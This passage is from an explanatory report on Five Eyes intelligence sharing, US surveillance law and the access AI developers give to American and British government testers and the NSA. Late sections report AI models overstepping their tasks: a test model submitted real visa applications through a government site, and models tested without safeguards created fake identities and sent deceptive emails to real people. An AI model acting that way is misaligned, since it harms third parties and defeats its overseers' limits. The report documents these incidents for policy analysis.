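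During the case, the British government published a summary of its agencies' rules for requesting intercepts from foreign partners. Normally, the agencies could request unanalysed intercepts only if they already had a warrant but couldn't obtain the communications without foreign help. In exceptional circumstances they could make a request without a warrant, as long as they weren't deliberately circumventing British law, for example when it was technically impossible for them to intercept the material themselves. A minister had to decide personally on any request made without a warrant. The agencies had to handle the material they received under the same internal rules as their own intercepts.

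On 5 December 2014 the tribunal held that the arrangements were lawful now that the public could read this summary. On 6 February 2015 it held that they had been unlawful before the disclosure, because people could not have known what safeguards existed. This was the tribunal's first ruling against the intelligence agencies in its fifteen-year history.

The win was narrow, because the tribunal didn't order GCHQ to stop using PRISM and the government fixed the legal defect for the future by publishing a few paragraphs. For a company, the most useful result is the published test for requests, which requires the agencies to justify asking an ally for information but doesn't give the company a right to learn that they have asked.

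### Big Brother Watch v UK

The claimants and other groups then took their complaints to the European Court of Human Rights. On 25 May 2021, its Grand Chamber ruled in *Big Brother Watch and Others v the United Kingdom* that Britain's own bulk interception regime had violated the right to privacy, partly because no independent body authorised the interception at the outset. But by twelve votes to five, it found no violation in the rules for receiving intelligence from foreign agencies.

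The difference follows from whose conduct the court was judging. The United States had carried out the interception on its own authority, so Britain was not responsible for that stage. Britain became responsible when it made a request and when it received the material. The court required three kinds of safeguard:

* The power to make requests must have a clear basis in domestic law, with effective guarantees against using it to get around domestic limits.
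* The receiving state must have adequate rules for examining, storing, passing on and destroying the material.
* An independent body must supervise the arrangements, and people must be able to seek a review afterwards.

The majority thought that Britain's published code met these requirements. The dissenting judges wanted stronger protection, including independent authorisation before the agencies could obtain the material. Their argument has some force, because a state that needs an independent body's approval to intercept in bulk has a reason to ask an ally for similar material if it can get it on easier terms. The majority relied on the ban on circumvention to prevent this, but outsiders have little chance of detecting a breach.

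The judgment binds only Britain among the Five Eyes, because the other four members haven't joined the convention. The case also concerned an older British statute, although the code now in force has similar conditions for requests. The judgment supports the conclusion that allied sharing can be lawful in Britain with the right safeguards, but it doesn't establish that data collected abroad met the standards Britain would have had to apply if GCHQ had collected it.

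### Section 702 after its expiry

Section 702 expired automatically on 12 June 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal* (2026), but collection under it continues because existing orders and directives to companies remain valid until they run out. The surveillance court reportedly approved the latest one-year authorisation in March. *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump's Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress* (Sledge, 2026) reports that agencies can continue until 17 March 2027. Until then, a company that refuses to obey a valid directive can still face contempt proceedings.

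The programme was growing before the law lapsed. Goitein cites official figures of 89,138 targets in 2013 and 291,824 in 2024. *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* gives the official estimate for 2025 as 349,823.

Congress may restore it soon. Baratta (2026) reported in *Intelligence Hawks Plot to Sneak Through Warrantless Spying* a plan to add it to the annual defence bill, which Congress had not settled as of 18 November. Senior Democrats on the intelligence committees support renewal before the new Congress takes over. Senator Ron Wyden and privacy groups oppose renewal without major reforms, especially a warrant requirement for searches of Americans' communications. That requirement would do little for a developer's foreign customers, since agencies could still search for their messages without a warrant.

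If Congress does nothing, the government will generally need a court order for each target from next March. To get one, it will have to show probable cause that the target is a foreign power or its agent, a test that many ordinary foreign customers would not meet. Two Republican committee chairs have asked the administration to draft an executive order to fill the gap if necessary. The lapse does not affect operations like MUSCULAR, because collection from cables abroad never depended on Section 702.

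### Whether AI developers and data centres are "providers"

The government can serve a Section 702 directive only on an "electronic communication service provider". The U.S. Code's *§ 1881. Definitions* lists several kinds of business under this term, three of which are relevant here.

One category is providers of electronic communication services, which let users send or receive messages. Email clearly qualifies. Whether a chatbot does is less certain, because the user is writing to the developer's own system rather than to another person. Features such as shared conversations strengthen the argument that it qualifies.

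Another type of provider offers a "remote computing service", which means computer storage or processing for the public, as a chapter published by Alston & Bird explains. An AI developer that runs prompts on its own servers and stores the conversations appears to offer such a service. This is probably the most straightforward basis for treating OpenAI or Anthropic as a provider.

Congress added the broadest category in April 2024, after the surveillance court sided with a company that had refused to take part. The category covers "any other service provider" with access to equipment that is or may be used to transmit or store communications, except homes, hotels, restaurants and certain community facilities. According to unnamed sources in NCJA's *Privacy Advocates Dispute Data Center Provision in Wiretap Bill*, the judges had found that a data centre service fell outside the old definition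 because it didn't itself let users send or receive messages. The new wording would cover that kind of data centre, and almost certainly those that run AI models.

Goitein argues that the clause is broad enough to include most businesses in the country. The Biden administration promised to use it only for the type of provider in the court case, but that type is still officially classified, and the promise does not bind later administrations. The promise offers AI developers little reassurance anyway, since the government could probably rely on the older remote computing category.

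No published ruling settles whether an AI developer is covered. OpenAI's and Anthropic's reports are consistent with being covered but don't prove it. OpenAI reported between 0 and 249 national security requests for the second half of 2025, a range that combines surveillance orders with letters seeking basic account details. Anthropic reported between 0 and 99 for 2024. The law makes companies report in such ranges, so both true numbers could be zero. Both companies state that the government can use the surveillance act to request content, which they define to include prompts and responses.

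Ordinary law enforcement already obtains this kind of data. OpenAI disclosed data in response to 62 of the 75 content requests it received in the second half of 2025. It received 146 content requests in the first half of 2026, according to its *Trust & transparency*.

### What these methods could capture

Customer and staff communications are the most exposed. Section 702 lets the US government target foreigners abroad, but not Americans, American companies or anyone in the United States. The government can target a foreign official abroad who uses an American chatbot and obtain the official's prompts and the replies. It could also target a foreign employee in a developer's overseas office if it had a foreign intelligence reason. It would then also collect messages that American colleagues sent to that employee, and an ally with access to the database might be able to read them.

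Test results, details of software flaws and research secrets become vulnerable to collection when people put them in messages or shared files. An American developer's internal report is hard to obtain lawfully while it stays on the company's systems in the United States. Once someone emails it to a foreign ministry, any of the five agencies that monitors the ministry might collect it. An intercepted message could also give access to a running model if it contained a password or access key that still worked.

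These methods are much less suited to collecting model weights than to collecting communications. Weights are files of hundreds of gigabytes or more, which developers have little reason to email. An order for a foreign customer's communications would not produce them, because the customer never receives a copy. MUSCULAR-style tapping could in principle copy weights as they moved between data centres, but only if the link was unencrypted and the agency was looking for them. Filters like those used in 2013, which discarded bulk machine traffic, might well discard such a file.

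A British developer that keeps its weights with an American cloud company has less legal protection. It is a foreign company located abroad, so the bar on targeting Americans doesn't cover it, and its cloud provider is clearly subject to Section 702. No public case has tested whether the government could compel the provider to hand over stored weights as well as messages. The government would also need to fit the request into one of the four approved subjects that Goitein lists: foreign governments and related entities, terrorism, weapons proliferation and the drug trade. A private London laboratory doesn't obviously belong under any of them. If the developer encrypts the weights and holds the only keys, an order to the cloud company would give the NSA nothing it could run or pass to an ally.

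## Rules that govern passing intelligence to an ally

An American intelligence report can pass through five controls on its way to an ally: classification, a release marking, originator control, minimisation and written assurances from the recipient. Officials decide at each stage. A company described in the report has no say in these decisions and usually lacks the clearance to read it.

Suppose the NSA intercepts messages between two officers of a hostile intelligence service. They are planning to steal model weights from Dunmore, an imaginary AI developer in San Francisco, and they quote from internal security notes they have already stolen. An NSA analyst writes a short report with one paragraph on the plot and another on the technical details. The technical paragraph explains the weak point in the system that stores the weights and names the engineer whose account the officers intend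 to use.

### Classification and release markings

The analyst first classifies the report under the NSA's guidance. Top secret, the highest American level, is for information whose disclosure could do exceptionally grave damage to national security. The main danger is that the hostile service would change its codes if it learned that the NSA was reading its messages. Dunmore's commercial losses count only if they would also harm the United States.

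The release marking on a US intelligence report determines whether GCHQ can receive it. The classification alone doesn't, because a British analyst with the right clearance can read top secret material. A report marked NOFORN can't go to any of the four partners, while one marked "REL TO" can go to the countries listed after those words.

The NSA's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2013) with Israel's signals intelligence unit, which Snowden leaked, is marked "TOP SECRET//COMINT//REL TO USA, ISR". The marking gives the classification, the type of material (communications intelligence) and the two countries cleared to hold it. Britain is not listed, so under that marking even GCHQ, the NSA's closest partner, was not entitled to a copy. Individual paragraphs have their own markings. For instance, the statement that the NSA routinely sends Israel raw intercepts is top secret, while the definition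 of a "U.S. person" is unclassified.

Each paragraph has its own marking, so the NSA can share part of a report. The analyst could clear the account of the plot for the Five Eyes and mark the technical paragraph NOFORN. The officials who approve releases might prefer to send both, since British developers may store their weights the same way. Either choice would be reasonable, and nobody has to consult Dunmore, even though the most sensitive details came from its files.

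If GCHQ reads about the plot and asks the NSA for the technical details it withheld, the NSA can issue a new version that includes them. A NOFORN marking therefore doesn't guarantee that a company's information won't be shared with a foreign government.

### Originator control

Suppose the NSA releases the whole report to Britain, and GCHQ then wants to warn Germany, where Dunmore rents a data centre. GCHQ must first get the NSA's consent under originator control, also called the third party rule. The 1961 General Security Agreement contains a version of this rule, and Privacy International considers the rule common in intelligence-sharing arrangements.

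The rule probably makes agencies more willing to share intelligence. If GCHQ could pass the report on freely, the NSA would have to assume that any of Britain's partners might see it, and each extra reader would make the hostile service more likely to discover the interception. Because the NSA can veto further sharing, it can give Britain the report without having to trust Britain's other partners.

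Dunmore benefits much less from the rule, because the originator is the agency that supplied the report, even when the information came from a company's files. The NSA can approve the German release without telling Dunmore, and the rule would not require it to stop if Dunmore objected, although trade-secret law or a contract might give the company separate grounds for complaint. The rule helps Dunmore only while its interests match the NSA's. They partly match here, because neither wants a description of the weak point to circulate, but they would diverge if the NSA decided that several more governments needed to know about it.

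The 1961 wording also restricts only release to a third government. It doesn't stop GCHQ from giving the report to another British department, including one that buys AI models or regulates the companies that make them. The agreement's limit on how the recipient may use the information should rule out some of these transfers, but the supplier is responsible for objecting and would first have to find out about the transfer.

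Privacy International argues that originator control can protect people as well as agencies, because it helps keep information away from services that would misuse it. Its example is Maher Arar. The Canadian government produced inaccurate intelligence about him, which reached the United States. American officials detained him for 12 days and then sent him to Syria, where he was tortured. The example doesn't fit the rule very well, though, because the harm began with the recipient, the United States, and didn't require a third government to see the Canadian intelligence. An effective limit on how the United States used the information would have mattered more than a limit on passing it on.

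The same rule can prevent a watchdog from seeing what its own country's agencies have received. According to Privacy International, governments have treated oversight bodies as third parties, so a parliamentary committee may need a foreign agency's consent to read material that agency shared with the committee's own country. Foreign partners are unlikely to give it. This interpretation goes further than the published 1961 text, since a British committee is not a third government.

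If Dunmore suspected GCHQ of misusing the report and complained to a British watchdog, the investigators might be able to read GCHQ's own records but not the report. But originator control doesn't always prevent this kind of review. When the Intelligence and Security Committee investigated GCHQ's use of PRISM in 2013, it examined a sample of intelligence reports. Privacy International suggests adding an exception to sharing agreements so that oversight bodies in both countries can review what their agencies exchange.

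Watchdogs can more easily inspect material that their own agency sends abroad, because the agency is the originator and they don't need foreign consent. This was the case in Canada when CSE failed to mask Canadian citizens' details in material it sent to allies.

### Minimisation and the Canadian metadata case

American minimisation rules protect US companies as well as individuals, so the report would normally call Dunmore something like "a US AI developer" and leave out the engineer's name.

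Analysts do not always mask the names of Americans. The NSA's memorandum with Israel describes minimisation as deciding whether information about an American is essential to understanding the intelligence. An analyst could easily conclude that Dunmore's name is essential, because a warning about a plot against an unnamed company is hard to act on. If the analyst masks the name, a British reader can ask the NSA for it, and the NSA decides whether to release it.

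Masking may not work even when the analyst attempts it. The memorandum requires Israel to hide identities "both by name and by context", so that a reasonably well-informed reader can't work out who is involved. Few companies have weights that a foreign service would go to this much trouble to steal, so a description of the storage system might be enough to identify Dunmore.

Hiding the name also does little to prevent the harm Dunmore fears most. Anonymity spares a private individual caught up in an intercept much of the damage, but a developer's secrets are just as useful to a reader who doesn't know whose they are. The report could explain a training method in full and still comply with the rule, as long as nobody could tell which company invented it.

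When agencies share large volumes of data, software has to mask identifying details, and it can fail without anyone noticing. In 2013, CSE discovered that it had been giving its Five Eyes partners metadata, including phone numbers and the times of calls, without properly disguising information that could identify Canadians. An official blamed a software flaw. According to Infotel, CSE's chief reported the problem to the defence minister and to Jean-Pierre Plouffe, the commissioner who reviewed the agency's work, and CSE stopped sharing the affected types of metadata.

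The public learned of this only in January 2016, when the government released Plouffe's annual report. Plouffe found that the failure broke both a ministerial directive and CSE's own policy (quoted in The Intercept, 2016), and later concluded that it had also broken the law. The defence minister, Harjit Sajjan, called the errors unintentional and said that the data did not allow anyone to identify specific Canadians. He refused to let the sharing resume until he was "fully satisfied" that effective protections were in place, according to The Express Tribune's *Canada stops sharing some spy info with allies after breach*.

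Sajjan's reassurance about identification is hard for outsiders to check. A phone number reveals little on its own, but a partner with other records may be able to match it to a person. The legal website Just Security raised the problem of preventing partner agencies from re-identifying Canadians in the data they receive. According to The Intercept, Plouffe's predecessor had warned an earlier defence minister that the partners might not be protecting Canadians' information.

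CSE has since described a different system. On its undated page *Sharing metadata with the Five Eyes cryptologic community*, CSE says that partners get access through predefined queries, which it checks against its legal and policy requirements. It rates the privacy risk as low to moderate. If partners now receive answers to approved queries instead of bulk files, this is an improvement because faulty software can expose less data, although it doesn't recover the data CSE had already sent.

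Oversight worked to some extent in this case, since CSE reported its own mistake, suspended the sharing and faced public criticism. But CSE found the mistake itself, and the affected Canadians had no realistic way of discovering it. A collection of CSE papers from a Canadian civil liberties group, BCCLA (2023), includes once-secret reports of the agency passing Canadians' information to its partners without properly removing their identities. If metadata about a Canadian AI developer's engineers' calls reached the other four countries, the developer would likewise depend on CSE to notice and on a minister or commissioner to tell the public.

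### Written assurances and the memorandum with Israel

When the NSA shares material that it hasn't minimised, it may ask the recipient to promise to mask Americans' identities. The clearest public example is its memorandum with Israel, which the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. shares raw intelligence data with Israel, leaked document shows* (2013) dates to 2009. Although Israel is outside the Five Eyes, the NSA was routinely sending it raw intercepts that American analysts had not reviewed, which could include Americans' calls and emails.

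The memorandum gives the Israeli unit a long list of duties. It must:

* not use the NSA's data or equipment to target Americans deliberately;
* restrict access to cleared staff who have had training in the rules;
* mask Americans' identities in anything it sends to other parts of the Israeli government;
* get the NSA's written permission before revealing a masked identity;
* keep files containing those identities for no more than a year;
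* tell the NSA at once when it finds an American's identity in the raw data, and send quarterly and annual reports.

The NSA agreed to provide training each year and to check samples of the files it sent. It also extended the protections to British, Canadian, Australian and New Zealand "persons", because it had separate agreements with those countries to safeguard their people's information. The memorandum doesn't define these terms, but if they include companies, as the American definition does, the protections would cover a London developer.

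These rules protect a company less than a government official. The Israelis must destroy any message to or from an American official as soon as they recognise it. If they find an email from Dunmore's head of security, they must report it and mask the sender's identity in any report they circulate, but they may still use the contents as intelligence.

Nobody can enforce these duties in court, because the memorandum creates no legal rights and both sides promise to settle disputes only by discussion. The NSA could stop sending data if it caught the Israelis breaking the rules. That is a serious threat to a partner that values the data, but the NSA decides whether to use it. A developer harmed by a breach could do nothing under the memorandum.

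When The Guardian, which first published the document, asked the NSA about it, a spokesperson did not deny that the raw data included personal information about Americans, according to the Mail & Guardian's version of the story. The emptywheel blog post *Information Sharing with Israel Raises Questions about Efficacy of NSA's Minimization Procedures* argued that such transfers undermine the surveillance court's supervision. The court can approve careful masking rules for the NSA, but these achieve much less if the NSA sends unmasked material abroad in return for promises that no court can enforce. The criticism is strongest for data that the NSA obtained under the court's supervision, and the memorandum doesn't specify how much of the raw material was obtained that way.

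In another leaked document, which the Guardian quoted in a story carried by Dawn, an NSA official described friendly intelligence services such as Israel's as one of the agency's biggest threats. The official added that, despite limits on what the NSA gave Israel, "we sometimes share more than we intended".

The memorandum also covers signals intelligence "technology and equipment" that the NSA supplies, which is a precedent for attaching conditions to a tool. If the NSA gave an ally an AI model, it could likewise demand a promise not to use the model against Americans. That promise would be hard to check once the ally was running the model on its own computers. The memorandum has no end date, but either side can terminate it by written notice.

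### Decisions to withhold material

The controls described so far help a government share intelligence safely, but its leaders can also decide to stop sharing. On 20 July 2025 Tulsi Gabbard, then the US Director of National Intelligence, reportedly ordered American agencies to withhold all information about the Russia-Ukraine peace talks from the other four members. CBS News first reported the order on 21 August, citing unnamed intelligence officials, according to The Kyiv Independent's *Trump's intelligence chief ordered halt to intelligence sharing on Russia-Ukraine peace talks*.

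The order marked all information on the Russia–Ukraine talks NOFORN, so agencies could give allies only what was already public. Meduza reported in *U.S. stops sharing intelligence on Russia–Ukraine talks with Five Eyes allies* (2025) that operational military intelligence was exempt, including what the United States gave Ukraine's forces. The order also limited sharing between American agencies, according to Novaya Gazeta Europe (2025).

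The government has not published the directive, so the evidence that it exists comes from CBS's sources. Gabbard resigned in June 2026, and it is unclear whether the order remained in force after she left. *Exclusive-US intelligence sharing has fractured under Trump, officials say* (Banco and Landay, 2026) later reported wider disruption, citing eight current and former officials and people briefed on the matter. Congress briefly stopped receiving intelligence reports from Gabbard's office after the American intervention in Iran in June 2025, and again after the capture of Venezuela's president in January 2026.

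A similar order could make every report about American AI developers NOFORN overnight. That would keep the Dunmore report from GCHQ, even if the analyst thought Britain needed it. Another official could reverse the order just as quickly, and Dunmore would have no right to be consulted on either decision.

Britain reportedly withheld intelligence from the United States in the same year. For years it had helped the US Coast Guard find boats suspected of carrying drugs in the Caribbean, so that crews could stop them and make arrests. In September 2025 the US military began blowing up such boats. *UK suspends some intelligence sharing with US over boat strike concerns* (Bertrand, 2025) reported on 11 November that Britain had stopped sharing this intelligence more than a month earlier. British officials believed the strikes, which had killed 76 people by then, were illegal, and feared their information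 would help select targets.

Canada reportedly kept working with the US Coast Guard but told the Americans not to use its intelligence for lethal strikes. This applies originator control to how the intelligence is used, and it depends on the recipient keeping to the condition. Britain apparently judged it safer to stop supplying the intelligence.

Neither government confirmed the British suspension. The US Secretary of State, Marco Rubio, called the report a "false story", according to Reuters, and said nothing had impeded America's ability to act. The British government at first neither confirmed nor denied it, and the foreign secretary, Yvette Cooper, later played it down, K24 Digital reported. Lord Hanson, a minister, told the House of Lords on 11 December that the Five Eyes frameworks "continue", that both foreign ministers had dismissed the reports, and that governments do not discuss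 the details of intelligence, according to Hansard (2025).

Those replies are consistent with a limited suspension. The overall frameworks could stay in place while Britain withheld one category of information, and the United States could continue its strikes using other sources. Two Democrats on the House intelligence committee, Himes and Castro (2025), took the reports seriously enough to ask Gabbard whether they were accurate. Their letter also cited the Dutch intelligence chiefs, who had said publicly that they were sharing less with the United States. The British suspension is therefore credible but unconfirmed.

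Britain's wider involvement in the region continued. Royal Navy personnel served on American warships in the Caribbean during the period of the strikes, according to Action on Armed Violence's *UK military personnel served on US warships in Caribbean during strikes*. In February 2026, according to Westminster Brief, a minister told Parliament that a British ship was supporting anti-trafficking operations co-ordinated by a US-led task force. That task force had typically received the British intelligence, but the minister's statement doesn't show whether Britain had resumed sending it.

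People who have run these agencies expect routine exchanges to survive such disputes. Sir David Omand, a former director of GCHQ, gave evidence to the House of Lords International Relations and Defence Committee for *The UK's future relationship with the US* (2025) a few days before the story about the boats broke. He thought sharing was as good as ever, and recalled that GCHQ and the NSA had worked closely on the Soviet intervention in Hungary in 1956 while their governments were at odds over Suez. John Brennan, a former CIA director, recalled that British officials asked about the rules of engagement before contributing intelligence to counterterrorism operations, because they wanted to be sure they could support what the Americans would do with it.

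In April 2026, the House of Lords International Relations and Defence Committee was cautiously optimistic but told the government to plan for political orders that make the United States a less reliable partner. By September, the head of MI6, Britain's foreign intelligence service, was looking for other partners to reduce the agency's dependence on American data, according to Intelligence Online's *Blaise Metreweli, prospectrice éperdue d'alliances de renseignement face à l'instabilité américaine* (2026).

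A developer can't rely on a political dispute between allies to stop its information from being shared abroad, because leaders can restrict other cooperation without restricting intelligence sharing. The Washington Post's *In secret memo, Hegseth restricts U.S.-Canada defense relationship* (November 2026) reported new limits on American defence ties with Canada. According to the newsletter article *U.S. Canada Defense Ties Restricted* (Brittiney V, 2026), a Pentagon spokesman said the guidance did not affect defence intelligence cooperation.

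## What AI developers give to government testers and intelligence agencies

AI developers voluntarily give American and British officials unreleased models, versions without the usual safeguards, details of how those safeguards work and, at the NSA, their engineers' time. Much less is public about what officials then pass to other governments. The published arrangements cover findings, testing methods and possible staff exchanges, but none provides for one government to give another a developer's model.

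### CAISI's agreements with five developers

CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing body within the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), has agreements with five developers. It announced the newest three, with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, on 5 May 2026, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. It had also renegotiated its older partnerships, with OpenAI and Anthropic, to match the Trump administration's priorities.

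The agreements let CAISI examine models before and after release. By May it had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of leading models that were still unreleased. Developers often supply versions with safeguards reduced or removed. Testers need these because they can't learn much about how good an attack program a model could write if it refuses to write one.

An intelligence agency would want the same version. CAISI is a civilian body, but evaluators from across the government may take part in its tests. They regularly give feedback through the TRAINS Taskforce, a group of officials from different agencies working on AI and national security. The NSA was a member when the Commerce Department created the taskforce in November 2024. A developer that deals only with CAISI may therefore be showing its model to the NSA too.

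The agreements also support testing in classified environments. NIST doesn't say whether this puts a copy of the weights outside the developer's systems. Classified networks are separate from the public internet, so a model tested on one presumably has to run inside it. But the machines might belong to a cloud company with security clearance, and the developer might still control the copy.

CAISI's tests measure what a model can do and sometimes find ways around its safeguards. One stated purpose of the agreements is to help the government understand "the state of international AI competition", which interests both intelligence officers and engineers. The announcement neither provides for nor rules out sharing results with foreign governments.

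The centre has changed since May. In September President Trump ordered the government to replace the term "artificial intelligence", according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026), and officials now prefer "super intelligence". CAISI has become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. Its staff report informally to a White House office, according to *Staff at U.S. center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story published by PBS News. ABC News' version, *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), adds that the centre has no permanent leader and has stopped publishing its research. Outsiders are now less likely to find out what the centre learns from developers, though officials close to the president may be finding out more.

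### Executive Order 14409 and the NSA director

Executive Order 14409, which Trump signed on 2 June 2026, gives the NSA a formal role in assessing commercial models. The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* requires officials to develop a classified process for measuring how well models can carry out cyber operations. The director of the NSA then decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models", after consulting the head of CISA, the president's science adviser and others. This requires the NSA to have some information about each candidate model.

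Under the order, developers can volunteer a covered model to the government for up to 30 days before they plan to release it to "other trusted partners", the organisations that get early access. Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) describes the period as 30 days before general release, reportedly cut from 90 after lobbying. But the order's wording allows the government to see a model before even the early users do. The order also rules out using this provision to create a compulsory licence for new models.

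The government's access is subject to "appropriate" requirements on confidentiality, cyber security, insider risk, intellectual property, use and nondisclosure. The last two matter most for sharing with allies. A limit on use could confine officials to testing the model, and a nondisclosure term could stop them from giving access or results to anyone outside the US government. The order sets neither limit and leaves the details to a later framework. It also creates no rights that a company could enforce in court.

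The order does not mention foreign governments, and it neither allows nor forbids officials to share a covered model with Britain. The government and developers are to choose the trusted partners together, to promote secure innovation and protect critical infrastructure. An allied cyber defence agency could arguably qualify, but the partners could also all be American companies.

The NSA may also learn about flaws that models find in other companies' software. The order told the Treasury to consult the NSA, CISA and the National Cyber Director in setting up a clearinghouse to find and confirm such flaws and coordinate repairs. Developers and operators of critical infrastructure can join voluntarily. If a developer reports a flaw there, the NSA might hear of it before users have installed the fix.

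Chatham House reports that a national security directive, issued three days after the order, required agencies to end contracts with AI companies that limit how the government uses their technology. The directive covers purchases, so it can coexist with the order, which covers testing. But a developer might find it hard to insist on strict limits during a 30-day test if the same government refuses them in a contract.

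Officials and companies settled the framework at a White House meeting on 4 August, but the administration decided not to publish it. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*, pieced together some of its terms from sources and other reports:

* It covers closed models that have state-of-the-art capabilities and present national security risks, although a person familiar with the briefing said that neither condition had a clear definition.
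* Developers should submit models that are as close to launch as possible.
* Officials from several agencies carry out the review.
* Submitted models stay in high-security environments that log access in detail.

The access logs would help a developer only if it could read them. They would record who had used the model, but not where the users' notes went afterwards. Nolan also relayed an Axios report that "employees would be limited from accessing models" during the review, and took "employees" to mean the developer's own staff. If so, the government might have freer access to a model for a few weeks than most of the people who built it.

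The framework was still unpublished on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. Representative Lori Trahan, who has co-sponsored a bill for civilian oversight, said in a statement quoted in Nolan's newsletter that AI governance should not be "buried inside the national security apparatus". Her objection is about accountability at home, but secrecy causes the same problem for allied sharing. The companies that attended the meeting may know whether the framework restricts such sharing, but their customers, smaller developers and the public don't.

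### Incident reports to the Super Intelligence Force

Developers also tell the government when their models misbehave. On 8 October 2026, Anthropic informed the State Department that a model it was testing had submitted 20 visa applications through the department's public website. The model was supposed to fill in a practice form. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) explains that the form failed to load, so the model found the real one. The department processed none of the applications.

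The next day, the leaders of the White House's Super Intelligence Force responded by declaring that all AI companies "must immediately disclose incidents involving their models" and repair any harm, and that the process was "not optional". Trump had announced the task force that month, and Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, chairs it. Curi, Caputo and Fried (2026), in *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate*, pointed out that the statement named no penalties or means of enforcement. Gold (2026), in *Trump AI directive sparks questions*, described it as a rare attempt by this administration to exert more power over AI companies.

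The legal basis is weak. The task force cited a memorandum of understanding with the leading developers, apparently the accord that Trump and AI chief executives signed in September. Six developers are involved, according to *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force* (Daws, 2026), and Trump has called the accord "morally binding". A company could probably refuse to report an incident without legally breaching the accord. But it would then have to deal with an administration that had publicly called reporting a national security obligation, so reporting is much less voluntary in practice than in law.

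The task force adopted its charter at its first official meeting, on 15 October, and commissioned a report on AI risks from the president's science advisers, according to Gold (2026), in *White House’s AI task force gets to work*. Emil Michael, a Pentagon undersecretary, will build the reporting system. According to Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, the system should give the government early warning of breaches, hacks and jailbreaks (ways of getting a model to ignore its safeguards). The task force did not discuss new laws or rules at the meeting. The next day, NIST, the NSA and CISA published voluntary advice on preparing for and responding to incidents.

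By November the task force was discussing how to get critical industries to report AI-powered attacks as well. *Trump AI task force targets AI-powered cyberattack reporting* (Constantin, 2026) noted that the American law behind much cyber information-sharing was due to expire in December.

An incident report can contain some of a developer's most sensitive information. The company may have to describe its network and the controls that failed during a breach, or provide the wording of a successful jailbreak. Recipients include the head of US intelligence and a senior Pentagon official.

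Clayton also holds the office Tulsi Gabbard held when she reportedly ordered agencies to withhold information about the Ukraine talks from the other four countries. The chair of the task force can therefore influence what allies receive. No published rule covers whether allies may see incident reports. American officials would sometimes have good reason to share one, for example if a model being tested in California broke into an Australian hospital's computers. A short warning without the developer's network plan would probably be enough for the hospital.

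### Anthropic's work with the NSA

The NSA's reported use of Anthropic's Mythos models goes well beyond testing. Axios first reported this use in April, citing two sources. Reuters could not immediately verify the report, and neither Anthropic nor the NSA had responded by publication (*National Security Agency is using Anthropic’s Mythos despite blacklist, Axios reports*, 2026). Curry (2026), in *NSA Reportedly Uses Anthropic’s Mythos AI Despite ‘Supply Chain Risk’ Designation*, writes that the NSA was using Mythos Preview to scan its own systems for weaknesses.

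Accounts differ on what the Anthropic engineers inside the NSA have been doing. Chatham House wrote that they reportedly help the agency use Mythos in operations against adversaries. But Сизов (2026), in *АНБ готує Anthropic Mythos для використання в кіберопераціях*, a Ukrainian summary of the Financial Times report on the engineers, noted that it was unclear whether the NSA was using the model or the engineers in active hacking operations. There is therefore better evidence that the engineers are there than that the model is being used in any particular way.

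Engineers can give an agency knowledge that an account alone can't, such as which instructions get the best work out of a model, where it tends to fail and how to adapt it to a new task. NSA staff would keep that knowledge even if Anthropic closed the account. Staff from allied agencies also work inside the NSA, although none of the reports mentions them working with Anthropic's engineers.

The NSA's access to the model itself seems easier to withdraw. DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access after White House imposes limits* that parts of the agency lost access to Mythos 5, a later version, in June. This would be unsurprising if the NSA was connecting to a service that someone else could switch off, but it is only weak evidence that the agency had no copy of the weights, because staff could also have been ordered to stop using one. No public report describes the NSA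 giving a Five Eyes partner access to either version.

### AISI's access and its ties to GCHQ

Britain set up AISI, under an earlier name, in November 2023. The UK government's founding paper for it, *Introducing the AI Safety Institute*, argued that only governments could run national security evaluations, because these require very sensitive knowledge. For example, to judge whether a model's advice would help someone build a weapon, a tester needs to know what a weapon-builder would find hard. AISI was therefore always likely to work closely with the security services.

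AISI has no legal power to make a developer share a model. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) explain in *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* that it relies on goodwill and that changing this would take legislation. eWeek's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents* reported in August 2026 that Britain had not announced compulsory testing. AISI has agreements with OpenAI, Anthropic and others, according to ARY News' *UK to work with other 'middle powers' on AI security, minister says*, but it had no legal remedy when it lost early access to new American models for 17 days that autumn.

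OpenAI and Anthropic gave the UK's AI Security Institute in-depth access for work on model security, including tools and safeguard details unavailable to the public, according to the institute's *How we’re working with frontier AI developers to improve model security*. But developers don't tell its researchers how they train their leading models, according to The Star's profile *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026). The published descriptions mention developers sharing access, weaknesses and some security details, but not training methods or copies of the weights.

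AISI sometimes tests models with protections turned off. In July 2026 it gave models internet access and disabled the developers' cyber classifiers, filters that detect and block hacking requests. Nolan reports that two of the models then took 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations, including creating fake identities and sending deceptive emails. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two.

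According to Eastern Eye, AISI reported the incident to the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the cyber defence arm of GCHQ. So part of a Five Eyes intelligence agency received at least some account of how American models had behaved without their normal protections. AISI had good reason to report the incident, since the models had targeted real people. Nothing public suggests that the NCSC passed the details to an ally.

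Other ties between AISI and the intelligence agencies are public. AISI's interim director, Adam Beaumont, used to be GCHQ's chief AI officer, according to the AI Security Institute. Its staff of about 100 come from British intelligence agencies, universities and technology companies, according to News Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), a reprint of the profile in The Star. When the government gave the institute its present name, it promised that AISI would work with the NCSC and the wider national security community, according to ADS's *UK AI Security Institute established*.

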